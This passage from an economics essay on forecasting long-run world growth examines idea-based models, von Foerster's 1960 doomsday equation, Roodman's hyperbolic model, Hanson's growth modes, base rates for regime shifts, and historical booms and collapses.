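In the other version, ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and there is good evidence that they do. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues, calculates that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This version therefore also divides the growth rate by the stock of ideas raised to a power β, and the paper's figures for the whole US economy suggest a β of about 3. With growth again starting at 2 per cent, the factors after a century are as follows.

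| | Ideas stay equally easy to find | Ideas get harder to find (β = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant number of researchers | 7.4 | 1.9 |
| Number of researchers falls 1% a year | 3.5 | 1.7 |

If ideas are getting harder to find, a falling population makes surprisingly little difference to growth within a century, because most of the slowdown would come even if the number of researchers just stopped growing. In recent decades that number has grown fast enough to hide the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. It grew that fast because countries put a larger share of their people into research, but they can't raise that share forever.

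A factor of 1.7 or 1.9 is about 0.5 to 0.65 per cent growth a year, below the 1.1 per cent at the bottom of the interval from the 113 countries. It is probably a little too low as a forecast for the world, because Jones's model describes the frontier and poorer countries could still grow by catching up. The timing of the population peak also helps. The United Nations' 2024 projections put it in the 2080s for the world, although it will come much earlier in many of the countries that do most of the research. A factor of about 2 is therefore a reasonable floor for world income per person over a century without disaster. Total GWP has no such floor. If population fell by 1 per cent a year, it would be 37 per cent of today's level in a hundred years. Even with each person 1.7 times as rich, GWP would be nearly two-fifths smaller.

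Neither route makes the average person poorer than now, because ideas remain available once someone has found them. Output per person would fall over a century only if there were a collapse. If the distribution in the survey by Christensen and colleagues is normal, the probability that people in 2100 will be poorer than people in 2010 is about 3 per cent. That figure depends on the shape of the distribution's tail, far from any observation. Single countries have collapsed, and Congo lost about 70 per cent of its output per person in the fifty years to 2004, but there has been no case since 1900 of most of the world collapsing together and failing to recover.

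## Projecting accelerating growth

In Müller and colleagues' model, the growth rate drifts at random, so a large economy is no more likely to speed up than a small one. But using De Long's figures, which cover a longer period, the research group AI Impacts found in *Historical economic growth trends* that growth rates rose roughly in line with the size of the world's economy and population. Projecting that relation forward, instead of the growth rate itself, gives a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity on a particular date.

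### Why the curve reaches infinity

Suppose a population of size *N* grows at a rate proportional to its size, so that

growth rate = *c* × *N*

where *c* is a constant. The simplest way to see where this leads is to follow 1/*N* instead of *N*. Each year *N* rises by *c* × *N*². When *N* rises by a small amount, 1/*N* falls by that amount divided by *N*², so the two squares cancel and 1/*N* falls by *c* every year, whatever the size of the population. A number that falls by the same amount each year must reach zero, and when 1/*N* is zero, *N* is infinite.

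For example, suppose a population starts at 1 unit and initially grows at 1 per cent a year. Then 1/*N* starts at 1, falls by 0.01 a year and reaches zero in year 100. In year 50 the population is 2 units and grows at 2 per cent. In year 75 it is 4 units and grows at 4 per cent, and in year 99 it is 100 units and grows at 100 per cent. At any point the time left is 1 divided by the growth rate, and the next doubling takes half of that time.

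Growth need not be exactly proportional to size. If the growth rate rises with *N* to some power *B*, the same argument works for 1/*N*^*B*, and

time left = 1 / (*B* × growth rate)

Any *B* above zero gives a finite-time singularity, while a *B* of zero gives ordinary exponential growth. If growth starts at 2 per cent a year, the singularity is 50 years away when *B* is 1 and 500 years away when *B* is 0.1.

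### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted this curve to the human population. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, as when fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply only until competition stops them. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate. By cooperating, people come to resemble a single player in a game against nature, and a larger coalition may play better. The three therefore let the growth rate rise with population and estimated from the data how steeply it rose.

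They gathered 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and tried to exclude figures that merely copied one another. The best fit was

*N* = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The power of 0.99 corresponds to a *B* of 1.01, so the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to size. The formula typically differed from the estimates by 7 per cent over nearly two thousand years.

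The predicted doomsday date had a margin of 5.5 years either way, which left room for a joke in the exact date. The point 0.87 of the way through 2026 is Friday, 13 November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in Gibbs's Newsweek article *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026).

The paper calculates that Charlemagne, using the population figures of his own day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960 the margin was about 10 years. This narrowing is not strong evidence for the date, because the margin would shrink in the same way before a date on which nothing happened. The time left depends on the growth rate, so a given percentage error in the growth rate gives a similar percentage error in the time left. Charlemagne had some 1,200 years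 left on the curve and Elizabeth about 450, so their margins were both roughly a quarter of the time remaining. The margins for Napoleon and for 1960 were about a seventh.

### Sixty-six years of checking

The table compares the formula with the United Nations' estimates, in billions of people.

| Year | Formula | United Nations | Growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
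| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 14% |
| Mid-2026 | about 480 | 8.3 | 270% |

For three decades the formula slightly underestimated the population. Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), an article by the historian Alan MacEachern, dates the end of its accuracy to around 1993, about when the curve overtook the real population. By 2020 the formula's figure was more than three times too high. Moving the doomsday date to the late end of its stated range, and changing nothing else, still gives too high a figure for 2020, about 15 billion people. Under the formula, each person would have had one square metre of land about eleven hours before the end, which fits the original paper's remark that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death".

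The formula's failure did not show in population totals for about twenty years. In 1968 the population grew by 2.1 per cent, while the formula gave only 1.7 per cent. The real rate then began to fall, and the formula's rate passed it in the mid-1970s. By then the actual population was larger than the formula predicted, so the totals did not cross until the 1990s. Anyone checking an accelerating forecast should therefore look at growth rates first.

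The forecast failed because people chose to have fewer children. Cohen's claim that von Foerster did not allow for this is slightly unfair, because the paper discusses a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold population steady. It would have to cut the birth rate to about half, or a little over two children per family, which von Foerster and colleagues expected to be extraordinarily difficult. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to Mapping Ignorance. Some governments, most notably China's, used coercion, but fertility also fell in most countries without it.

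When the date arrived, much of the commentary was about how seriously the prediction had been meant. DeGeurin (2026) called the estimate "dead wrong" in the *Popular Science* article *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*. *Science*, which had published the original paper, ran a reflection by the economist Javier Birchenall titled *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*. The complex-systems researcher Luis Rocha wrote that Birchenall covered the paper's modelling innovation, early successes and eventual failure, but missed the joke. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, who wanted to show that a stationary model was hopeless and that people should act on population growth before the planet's limits curbed it.

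The documents are less clear. Drawing on von Foerster's archive, MacEachern found in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026) that von Foerster defended the article in print and never broke character. He wrote a withering reply to one letter, then learned that the letter was a joke and had to rewrite his reply in a hurry. MacEachern doubts that the three believed in the date, but does not think the papers settle what von Foerster intended.

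His intention matters little when testing the method. The paper's subtitle gives the date at which population would approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". The equation described those two millennia very well, but population stopped growing that way within a decade of the paper's publication.

### More people, more ideas

The 1960 paper offered only a loose reason for the acceleration, that larger coalitions do better. The economist Michael Kremer gave a more exact one in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), building on work by the demographer Ronald Lee.

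Kremer assumes a fixed amount of land. With given techniques, each extra person adds less food than the last, so a population grows until income per person falls to subsistence. Its size therefore depends on its technology, and if better farming lets the same land support 10 per cent more people, the population soon grows by 10 per cent. Kremer then assumes that each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful. Since everyone can use an idea without using it up, a population ten times larger improves its technology ten times as fast. These assumptions make the population's growth rate proportional to its size, which corresponds to a *B* of 1, very close to the 1960 fit. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes this loop as more ideas leading to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas.

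Kremer also tested the idea on separate populations. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Europe, Asia and Africa. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have pulled ahead. As expected, by about 1500 Eurasia and Africa were the most densely populated and technically advanced, followed in order by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. This evidence is suggestive but not very strong, because there are only a handful of cases and large regions differ from small ones in other ways, such as the range of plants and animals available to domesticate.

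The loop requires every gain in output to lead to more people. This stopped happening in the richer countries in the late nineteenth century, and later in most others, as families used higher incomes to live better and had fewer children. Kremer's model allows for this by having population growth rise with income among the poor and fall with it among the rich. Since 1968 the world's population has more than doubled while its growth rate has halved, whereas the loop requires the growth rate to rise with population. More people may still produce more ideas, which would help explain why income per person keeps rising. For growth to accelerate as before, something else would have to replace the extra people, and AI is a candidate.

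### Adding chance to the curve

Roodman fitted his curve to gross world product (GWP), whose growth has slowed less than population growth. He hoped that including random variation in the model would make infinite GWP in finite time possible rather than inevitable.

In his model, the growth rate rises with the level of output, but random shocks constantly push output up or down. These shocks have lasting effects. A plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, and a century of good luck speeds it up. Fitted to the record since 10,000 BCE, the model has a *B* of about 0.55, so the growth rate doubles each time GWP rises about 3.5-fold.

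Simulated histories that begin in 10,000 BCE vary widely. Of twenty that Roodman plotted, one explodes by 3000 BCE and others have not exploded by 5000 CE. The median explosion comes in 1527. When the simulations start from actual output in 2019, the median is 2047, and 95 per cent of explosions fall within 16 years of that date. The chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69, so chance in these simulations mainly affects when the explosion happens. On the smooth curve that ends in 2047, GWP passes $500 trillion (in 1990 dollars) in 2037, and explosive growth of 30 per cent a year begins around 2041.

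The world economy has grown more slowly than this date requires. With 28 years left in 2019 and a *B* of 0.55, output should have been growing at 1 / (0.55 × 28), or 6.5 per cent a year, but growth had averaged about 3.7 per cent since 2000. The gap has since widened. The smooth curve rises by about 55 per cent between 2019 and 2025, while the International Monetary Fund's yearly growth rates, which include the pandemic, add up to a little under 20 per cent.

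By the same formula, an economy growing at 3.7 per cent has 1 / (0.55 × 0.037), or 49 years, left before the explosion, which moves the date from 2047 to about 2068. If catch-up by poorer countries is running out and 2 per cent is the better guide, the date moves to about 2110. Both dates fall within the next century, but the choice of starting rate can move the forecast by 63 years, so it is not precise to within 16 years.

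### Testing the model against its own past

Roodman also checked whether the model could have forecast the history it describes. He fitted it to data up to 1700, simulated many paths from 1700 to 1820, and found the percentile of the simulated range at which actual output in 1820 fell. He did this for 14 dates in all, from 1600 to 2019. If the model is right, the percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the percentile for one date should not help predict the next.

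Output in 1820 was $741 billion, at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths. The outcomes for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the model had by then been refitted to include the earlier rise. If the model were correct, the chance of three such results in a row among 14 dates would be about 1 in 90. The four results since 1990 were all at low percentiles, because growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

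Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the past and that the model cannot fully account for a change as sudden as the industrial revolution. A forecast made with the model in 1700 would have underestimated growth over the next two centuries, and one made in 1990 would have overestimated it over the next thirty years. Few other long-run models have been tested this way, and the test at least shows the size and direction of this model's errors.

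### Did growth accelerate before 1700?

The low results since 1990 count against the curve as a forecast, and it may not describe the distant past either. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, tested the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century, and found very little support for it. Growth certainly sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but a single transition from slow to fast growth explains that at least as well as a smooth acceleration over ten thousand years.

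Most of his case concerns the data. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures from 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He considers archaeological estimates better grounded, and these, if anything, conflict weakly with steady acceleration. He also doubts Kremer's explanation. With newer data for one key parameter, the model may not produce hyperbolic growth, and it probably overstates how much invention contributed to the growth of early farming populations.

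Early population estimates are too uncertain to show whether growth accelerated before 1500. McEvedy and Jones put world population at 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. These estimates imply that annual growth rose from 0.037 per cent in the first period to 0.061 per cent in the second. If the true figure for the year 1 was 255 million, 1.5 times their estimate, growth would instead have fallen from 0.042 per cent to 0.034 per cent. An error of that size is quite possible, and Guinnane found that McEvedy and Jones chose their total for the year 1 partly to fit a rising curve.

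The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, accepted that the figures between the years 1 and 1500 are too noisy to use. But he argued that dropping them still leaves the clearest evidence for acceleration, the rise in growth since 1500, which a series of separate exponential eras fits badly. Such a series also has more adjustable parameters than a single curve, so it should fit the past better, and a good fit is weaker evidence for it. Christiano suggested that apparent jumps could come from a small, fast-growing part of the world that gradually becomes most of it. This part barely affects world totals while it is small, but the average growth rate rises sharply when it becomes large.

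Roodman conceded in his reply that growth quite plausibly accelerates in episodes, and he put real weight on the possibility that all the episodes are over. But he objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth is exactly proportional to size, a *B* of 1, while any *B* above zero leads to a singularity. He also objected that Garfinkel had compared the curves mostly by eye, without specifying how large or how persistent the errors around each curve should be. Without that, a forecaster can make any model fit by treating the gaps between curve and data as noise.

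The second objection is sound, and it applies to most of the literature. The first matters less for a bound on the next hundred years, because the size of *B* determines that bound. An economy growing at 3.7 per cent reaches infinite output within a century only if *B* is above about 0.27. With a *B* of 0.1, that takes about 270 years, and output grows by a factor of about 95 in the next hundred, compared with 38 at a steady rate. The early data are too poor to distinguish a *B* of 0.1 from zero, and the steady growth of rich countries since 1900 fits a *B* closer to zero than to 0.55.

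The dispute between the hyperbolic and episodic views cannot settle whether growth will jump again. Roodman pointed out that episodes could continue, and Hanson's version of the episodic view implies a very large jump within the next century. Roodman also argued that giving even slight credence to the hyperbolic model raises the estimated odds of extreme outcomes, because the model's distribution of future output has such a long upper tail.

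### What to do with an infinity

Nobody in this debate expects infinite output. The economist Robert Solow once joked that exceeding any bound eventually is very different from doing so before Christmas. There are several other interpretations of the date when a model's output becomes infinite.

The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, whom Roodman quotes, treat such a singularity as a sign of an abrupt change of regime, like water freezing. The historian and sociologist Andrey Korotayev, who has fitted hyperbolic curves to the growth of complexity on Earth, reads it as an inflection point, around which the pace of change begins a long slowdown. Population roughly followed this pattern, but its slowdown began almost sixty years before the projected date of the singularity.

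Roodman's own explanation is that the equations leave out something that can be ignored only when growth is slow. One candidate is delay. The equations assume that inventions spread across the world instantly, but real ones take years to adopt. Another is natural resources, which production uses up. When he added them to the model, a simulated economy took off, exhausted them and collapsed. He treats that run as a sign that accelerating systems are unstable, not as a forecast.

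The effect of delay, at least, can be quantified. Suppose output now doubles every 19 years and accelerates with a *B* of 0.55 until adoption times stop the doubling time from shrinking further. Growth then continues with that doubling time.

| Shortest possible doubling time | Years until growth reaches it | Growth factor over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 19 years (no acceleration) | 0 | 38 |
| 15 years | 10 | about 96 |
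| 10 years | 24 | about 640 |
| 5 years | 37 | about 73,000 |

Every accelerating row has the same starting point and the same value of *B*, yet the results differ by a factor of several hundred. Nearly all of the difference comes from the floor on the doubling time, which a forecaster cannot find by fitting a curve to past output. The closest thing to an observed floor is the fastest growth so far, about 5 per cent a year in the 1960s, which doubles the world economy every 14 years. The 15-year row therefore amounts to a century of growth at close to that pace.

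## Past breaks in growth as a guide to the next

The world economy has never doubled in less than about 14 years. In 1700 it had never doubled in less than a couple of centuries, so the shortest doubling time on record can stand for millennia and then fall by a factor of more than ten. Smooth curves fitted to the whole record handle such breaks badly, and the industrial revolution was unexpected under Roodman's. A forecaster can instead treat past breaks as a reference class, using them to estimate how often breaks happen and how large they tend to be. Hanson's growth modes are the best-known attempt to do this.

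### Hunting, farming and industry

Hanson used 54 estimates of world output going back to 2 million BCE. They are De Long's figures, except that Hanson replaced the oldest population figures with newer estimates from genetic evidence. Hanson first treated output as a sum of quantities, each growing exponentially at its own fixed rate. A fast-growing quantity can be tiny for most of history and still overtake the others. Four quantities, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, fit the data with an average error of 1.8 per cent. The best hyperbolic curve has an average error of 10 per cent and reaches infinity in 2004.

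The two slowest quantities match hunting and farming. The 58-year one, which dominates from 1730 to 1903, matches nothing in particular. Hanson thinks it is there only because industry took over from farming more gradually than a plain sum allows. His second version therefore has three modes and lets the data decide how abrupt each handover was. If *x* is the output of the old mode and *y* that of the new one, total output is

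(*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

When *a* is 1, the total is the plain sum of the two modes' sizes, *x* and *y*. A large *a* makes the economy switch suddenly to whichever mode is bigger, and an *a* close to zero makes the change very slow. Total growth is an average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by *x*^*a* and *y*^*a*. The best-fitting *a* is 2.4 for the move from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the move to industry. With *a* that low, industry already had a third of the weight when it was a thousandth of the size of the old economy. Hanson attributes the difference to hunters and farmers competing for the same land, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry improved farming.

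| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over previous mode | Doublings of world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | unknown | 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 152 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 246 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | 144 times | more than 9.2 |

The top row tracks the size of the largest animal brains rather than economic growth. Hanson includes it because the largest brains seem to be what was growing steadily before there were people.

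The strangest entry is in the bottom row, which dates the start of industry's dominance to 2020. When an earlier draft gave 2019, Finney (2000) took the date for a typing error and asked in a mailing-list reply whether farming could really still outweigh industry. Hanson answers that much of the modern non-farm economy must count as part of the "old" mode. If so, the labels "farming" and "industry" do not describe what the equation separates. He tentatively suggests that the new mode may be the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists.

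### From the last jumps to the next

Hanson then assumes that the next jump will resemble the earlier ones, so he uses each past speed-up to estimate the next. An economy that doubles every 6.3 years, or 329 weeks, would double every 1.3 weeks after a 246-fold speed-up, and in a little over two weeks after either of the other two. He calls this a "remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate", but the precision comes from three ratios that happen to be similar.

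To estimate the date of the next break, he assumes that each mode produces about as much growth as earlier ones did before another replaces it. The estimate depends heavily on which equation he uses and on what he counts as a mode's growth.

| Version | What stays alike across modes | Dates from economic modes | Date from brain growth | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three modes, adjustable handover | Growth in world output that the mode adds | 1976, 1996 | 2072 | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
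| Three modes, adjustable handover | Growth of the mode itself while it dominates | 2067, 2075 | 2120 | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| Four modes, plain sum | Growth in world output that the mode adds | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 | 3 weeks to 4 years |

Three of these dates have passed without a jump. The two equations fit the past almost equally well, with average errors of 1.7 and 1.8 per cent, but their slowest and fastest forecasts of the next doubling time differ by a factor of about 150.

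The forecast also changed between versions. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a 1998 message, Hanson expected a new mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In the May 2000 draft, he concluded that the world "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century. In the December 2000 version, which Cold Takes quotes, the world "could see" one, with a doubling time of two weeks or less, and the abstract of Hanson's later text only "weakly suggests" it. In 2008, Hanson wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that an economy doubling every 15 years would speed up 60 to 250 times and double every week to every month. But speeding up a 15-year doubling time by that much gives three weeks to three months, and the shorter range follows only from the 6.3-year figure.

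Either range is too fast to give a useful growth factor for a century. An economy that doubles every two weeks grows 67 million times larger in a year, so it would hit physical ceilings almost at once. Even the slowest case in the table, a four-year doubling time that begins in 2066, would multiply output by about 200,000 by 2126. The method also has no built-in stopping point. Roodman (2020) points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that a cascade of such modes leads to a singularity too, although each mode is exponential. If a mode with a two-week doubling time lasted eight doublings, and each later mode also lasted eight doublings but grew 150 times faster than the one before, the infinite series would end in about four months. Hanson expects physical limits to end the sequence at most a few decades after the next jump.

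### Testing the method on history

Hanson tested both equations by fitting them to data that stopped in 1900. The plain sum forecast that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the 37-fold growth in his figures. The version he prefers forecast only 22-fold growth, mainly because it predicted that industry would not become dominant until 2060. He concluded that the method estimates speeds better than dates.

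A similar exercise for 1700 supports him. Someone who knew only the two earlier speed-ups, by factors of 152 and 246, would have forecast that the doubling time would fall from farming's 909 years to between four and six years. The actual figure was about 15 to 20 years, so this forecast was roughly three or four times too fast, but a forecast of steady growth would have been wrong by a factor of about fifty. The same method would have been far off on timing. If farming had lasted 8.9 doublings, as hunting did, industry would have come to dominate around the year 3200.

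Hanson's equations fit the years since he wrote less well. His preferred equation implies that the economy should have grown 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, and the plain sum implies 2.4-fold, but it only doubled. The preferred equation also has annual growth rising towards the industrial mode's 11.6 per cent and passing 5.9 per cent about now, when the world is actually growing at around 3 per cent. The gap matters even if no new mode arrives, because over the next hundred years the industrial mode alone gives a growth factor of about 1,100 under the preferred equation and about 100 under the plain sum, compared with 38 if growth continues at its 2000 to 2019 rate.

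It is also unclear whether the cases are separate events. *Phase transitions and AGI*, a 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that they are, because changes in fertility, cities and politics accompanied each one. A commenter on the essay gave estimates that English output grew by 0.6 per cent a year from 1476 to 1781 and by 2 per cent a year from then until the early twentieth century. Growth of 0.6 per cent a year doubles an economy in little more than a century, far faster than farming societies normally managed, so it is hard to tell whether the break had happened by 1476. The essayist conceded that the picture was less clear than it had seemed.

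Nielsen (2015) divides the same history differently. He fits three stretches of hyperbolic growth to world population, with transitions from 500 BCE to 500 CE, from 1200 to 1400, and from 1950 to now. These transitions include neither farming nor the industrial revolution. Someone who used Nielsen's breaks as the reference class would conclude that the world is now in a transition whose outcome is unknown.

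### A base rate from two endings

If the modes are real, one can estimate the chance that the present one will end within a century. The LessWrong essay measures time in doublings of world output instead of years. Hunting lasted 8.9 doublings, farming lasted about 7.5, and industry has lasted about 10 so far. That makes two endings in 26.4 doublings, or a 7.6 per cent chance of ending per doubling.

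Two cases cannot pin down a rate, so the essay treats the rate as unknown, gives it a prior that favours no particular scale, and updates on the cases. The chance that the mode ends within the next *n* doublings then works out at

1 − (26.4 / (26.4 + *n*))²

At 3 per cent growth, a century contains 4.3 doublings, which gives a 26 per cent chance of another break in growth. At 2 per cent growth, it contains 2.9 doublings, and the chance is 19 per cent.

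These point estimates are very uncertain. The same calculation gives a 90 per cent interval of 1.3 to 18 per cent for the rate per doubling, which implies a chance of 6 to 54 per cent over 4.3 doublings.

The estimate also depends on the shape of the distribution. If the essay uses a heavy-tailed distribution, which allows a few modes to last far longer than the rest, the chance for the century falls to about 9 per cent. Half of the probability then lies on modes that last more than 170 further doublings. The essayist rejects this distribution because so much growth is probably physically impossible. That is a good reason to distrust the far tail, but it doesn't settle what happens in the next four doublings.

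The largest effect comes from the choice of clock.

| How the forecaster counts | Past cases | Chance of a regime shift in the next century |
|---|---|---|
| By centuries since 2 million BCE | 2 in 20,000 | 0.01% |
| By centuries since 10,000 BCE | 2 in 120 | 1.7% |
| By doublings, heavy-tailed | 2 in 26.4 | 9% |
| By doublings, constant chance | 2 in 26.4 | 26% |

Counting by centuries gives a hundred years of hunting, in which almost nothing changed, the same weight as the twentieth century. Hanson suggests a reason to prefer doublings. A new mode may need an economy of a certain size, or the number of chances to discover one may grow with the economy. This causal theory is plausible, but the two cases can't confirm it. A forecaster who uses 26 per cent is therefore assuming that scale causes the breaks.

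Both past modes ended in speed-ups, so the count is no evidence about a mode that ends in a slowdown, as population growth has been doing since 1968. Steady growth in recent decades is weak evidence against a break because, according to the essay, earlier breaks became visible less than half a doubling time ahead, which today would mean under ten years' warning. Coefficient Giving similarly argues that 120 years of steady growth at the frontier cannot rule out another rise. If a break did come within about a century, the essayist put the chance that advanced AI would be the cause at around 65 per cent, mainly for lack of another candidate.

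### The fastest growth within the industrial era

Some countries have grown far faster than the world average, and forecasters sometimes cite this as proof that the whole world could grow that fast. Werker (2012), in *Learning from Double-Digit Growth Experiences*, searched national accounts from 1960 to 2010 for economies that averaged at least 10 per cent growth a year for eight years or more. He found 33 cases, and no country did it twice. Most were short, but Botswana's lasted 28 years and China's 33. At 10 per cent a year, an economy grows 23-fold in 33 years.

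Most of these cases had causes that could not be repeated on a world scale. Exports of natural resources drove or enabled 17 of the 33. When a country starts to pump oil, its recorded output rises by the market value of the oil, whatever happens to the rest of the economy. Nine countries were recovering from conflict, including Liberia, which was regaining part of a catastrophic loss from 1992 to 2004. Nine relied on foreign aid or money that emigrants sent home. Several had more than one of these causes. Werker's figures are also for total output, so they include the effect of population growth, which averaged 2.8 per cent a year in the fast growers.

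The East Asian cases are more interesting because they depended less on luck. At a slightly lower threshold, the *Growth Report* counts 13 economies that have grown by 7 per cent a year or more for at least 25 years since 1950. The Asian Century Institute's *Asia's growth miracle* (2014) lists them, and nine are in East or South-East Asia. Werker credits Japan's boom in the 1960s to high savings, skilled workers and the adoption of technology, and China's to market reforms. Because these economies were catching up, they could install in a few decades what the leading economies had taken a century or more to develop.

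That advantage shrinks as a country uses it. An economy that starts with a tenth of the frontier's output per person and grows at 7 per cent a year, while the frontier grows at 2 per cent, catches up in 48 years and then has nothing left to copy. Roodman notes that Japan's fast growth was temporary, while output per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7 per cent a year since 1820.

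Most booms fade well before the gap closes. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, compared each country's growth in one decade with its growth in the next. The correlation was only 0.24 to 0.36, and a country's growth in the 1990s accounted for less than 6 per cent of the variation in growth in the 2000s. In their simplest equation, next decade's growth is 2.3 per cent plus about a fifth of this decade's, so a country growing at 9 per cent per person would slow to about 4 per cent in the following decade and 3 per cent in the one after. China grew faster than that, at roughly 5.5 per cent a year in the decade after the paper appeared, but still slowed a great deal.

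Catch-up gives a rough estimate of how much the world could gain without a new growth mode. On the World Bank's measure, the United States produces about $75,000 per person, or roughly 3.4 times the world average. If every country caught up with the United States by 2126 and American output per person kept growing at 1.7 per cent a year, world output per person would grow by a factor of 3.4 × 5.4, or about 18. That is almost exactly the top of Müller and colleagues' 67 per cent interval, but it requires complete convergence, which is very unlikely in their model.

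Wartime booms show that an economy at the frontier can also surge. Output in the United States nearly doubled between 1939 and 1944, growing about 14 per cent a year. But the Depression had left millions of people out of work and factories idle, and government orders put them to use, along with many women who had not had paid jobs before. An economy can grow this way only until it runs out of spare capacity. Output fell by more than a tenth after the war. The economic historian Robert Higgs has argued that much of the boom was never real, because national accountants valued munitions at prices the government set.

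### The largest falls

The same approach can be used for decline, but the worst declines come from periods with poor records, and their sizes are disputed.

The Black Death reached Europe in 1347. Historians long estimated that it killed about a third of the population, but Ole Benedictow has argued for 60 per cent. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues estimate that England's population fell from 4.8 million in 1348 to 2.6 million in 1351, and that later outbreaks reduced it to 1.9 million by 1450. Survivors had more land each, so output per person rose and total output fell by less than population. The losses were probably uneven across Europe. Pollen preserved in lakes and bogs shows that farming shrank sharply in some regions and held steady or expanded in others, which is hard to reconcile with half the population dying everywhere.

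The Americas after 1492 suffered the largest known fall in population on a continental scale. Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that about 60 million people lived there when Columbus arrived and about 6 million in 1600, after epidemics, war and forced labour. Few dispute that the fall was enormous, but estimates of its size depend almost wholly on the starting population, which scholars have put as low as 8 million and above 100 million.

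When a state collapses, it often loses records as well as people. Chinese registers list about 53 million people in 755, just before the An Lushan rebellion, and 17 million in 764. Most historians think the registered population fell by two-thirds mainly because the government had lost the ability to count and tax people, not because they had died.

| Place and period | Start | End | Growth factor |
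|---|---|---|---|
| Americas, 1492–1600 | 60 million | 6 million | 0.1 |
| England, 1348–1450 | 4.8 million | 1.9 million | 0.4 |
| World, 1340–1400 (Biraben) | 443 million | 374 million | 0.84 |
| World, 1300–1400 (McEvedy and Jones) | 360 million | 350 million | 0.97 |

The two world estimates, by the demographer Jean-Noël Biraben and by McEvedy and Jones, make the fourteenth century the worst on record, with a fall of between 3 and 16 per cent. In McEvedy and Jones's figures, it is the only century since the year 1 in which world population shrank, so the base rate is one in twenty, or 5 per cent, with a standard 95 per cent interval of 0.1 to 25 per cent. Biraben's figures also fall by a fifth between 200 and 400, which makes three shrinking centuries and a base rate of 15 per cent, with an interval of 3 to 38 per cent. Even these intervals assume that the coming century is drawn from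 the same distribution as the past ones.

Past collapses are a poor guide to how bad a century could get. They stayed regional because regions had little contact. World population rose from about 425 million to 545 million in the sixteenth century, even as the Americas were emptying. A disease or a failure of trade can now reach every continent within weeks. Roodman thinks the most likely causes of a very large shock are man-made, such as nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic, for which the centuries before 1945 offer no cases. The historical record also can't include a collapse that left no survivors, because no one would have been left to record it. The 16 per cent fall is therefore only the worst that the world is known to have been through within a single century.

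## Growth theory: what could raise the rate and what could hold it down

Growth theory is the branch of economics that studies what output depends on, which of those inputs people can make more of, and whether making more of them speeds up the next round of production. Forecasters can use it to look for a mechanism that would make growth speed up again, which fitted curves and counts of past breaks don't provide. Von Foerster's equation failed because it didn't represent why people have children. Most of the equations in growth theory are short enough to work by hand.

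### Why a fixed supply of workers keeps growth steady

The usual starting point is a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output:

output = *A* × *K*^0.3 × *L*^0.7

Here *K* is capital (machines, buildings, computers), *L* is labour, and *A* is technology, meaning how much people can produce with given amounts of capital and labour. The exponents roughly match the shares of income that go to owners of capital and to workers. They add up to 1 because doubling every factory and its workforce should double output, which economists call the replication argument.

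Doubling capital alone raises output by only 23 per cent, since 2^0.3 is 1.23. The workers are already busy with the machines they have, so each extra machine adds less than the last. Because of these diminishing returns, saving can't drive growth forever. Suppose an economy has an output of 100 and capital of 300, saves a fifth of its output, and loses a twentieth of its capital to wear each year. In the first year it invests 20 and loses 15, so its capital grows. Once capital reaches about 450 and output 113, wear cancels out the new investment and growth stops.

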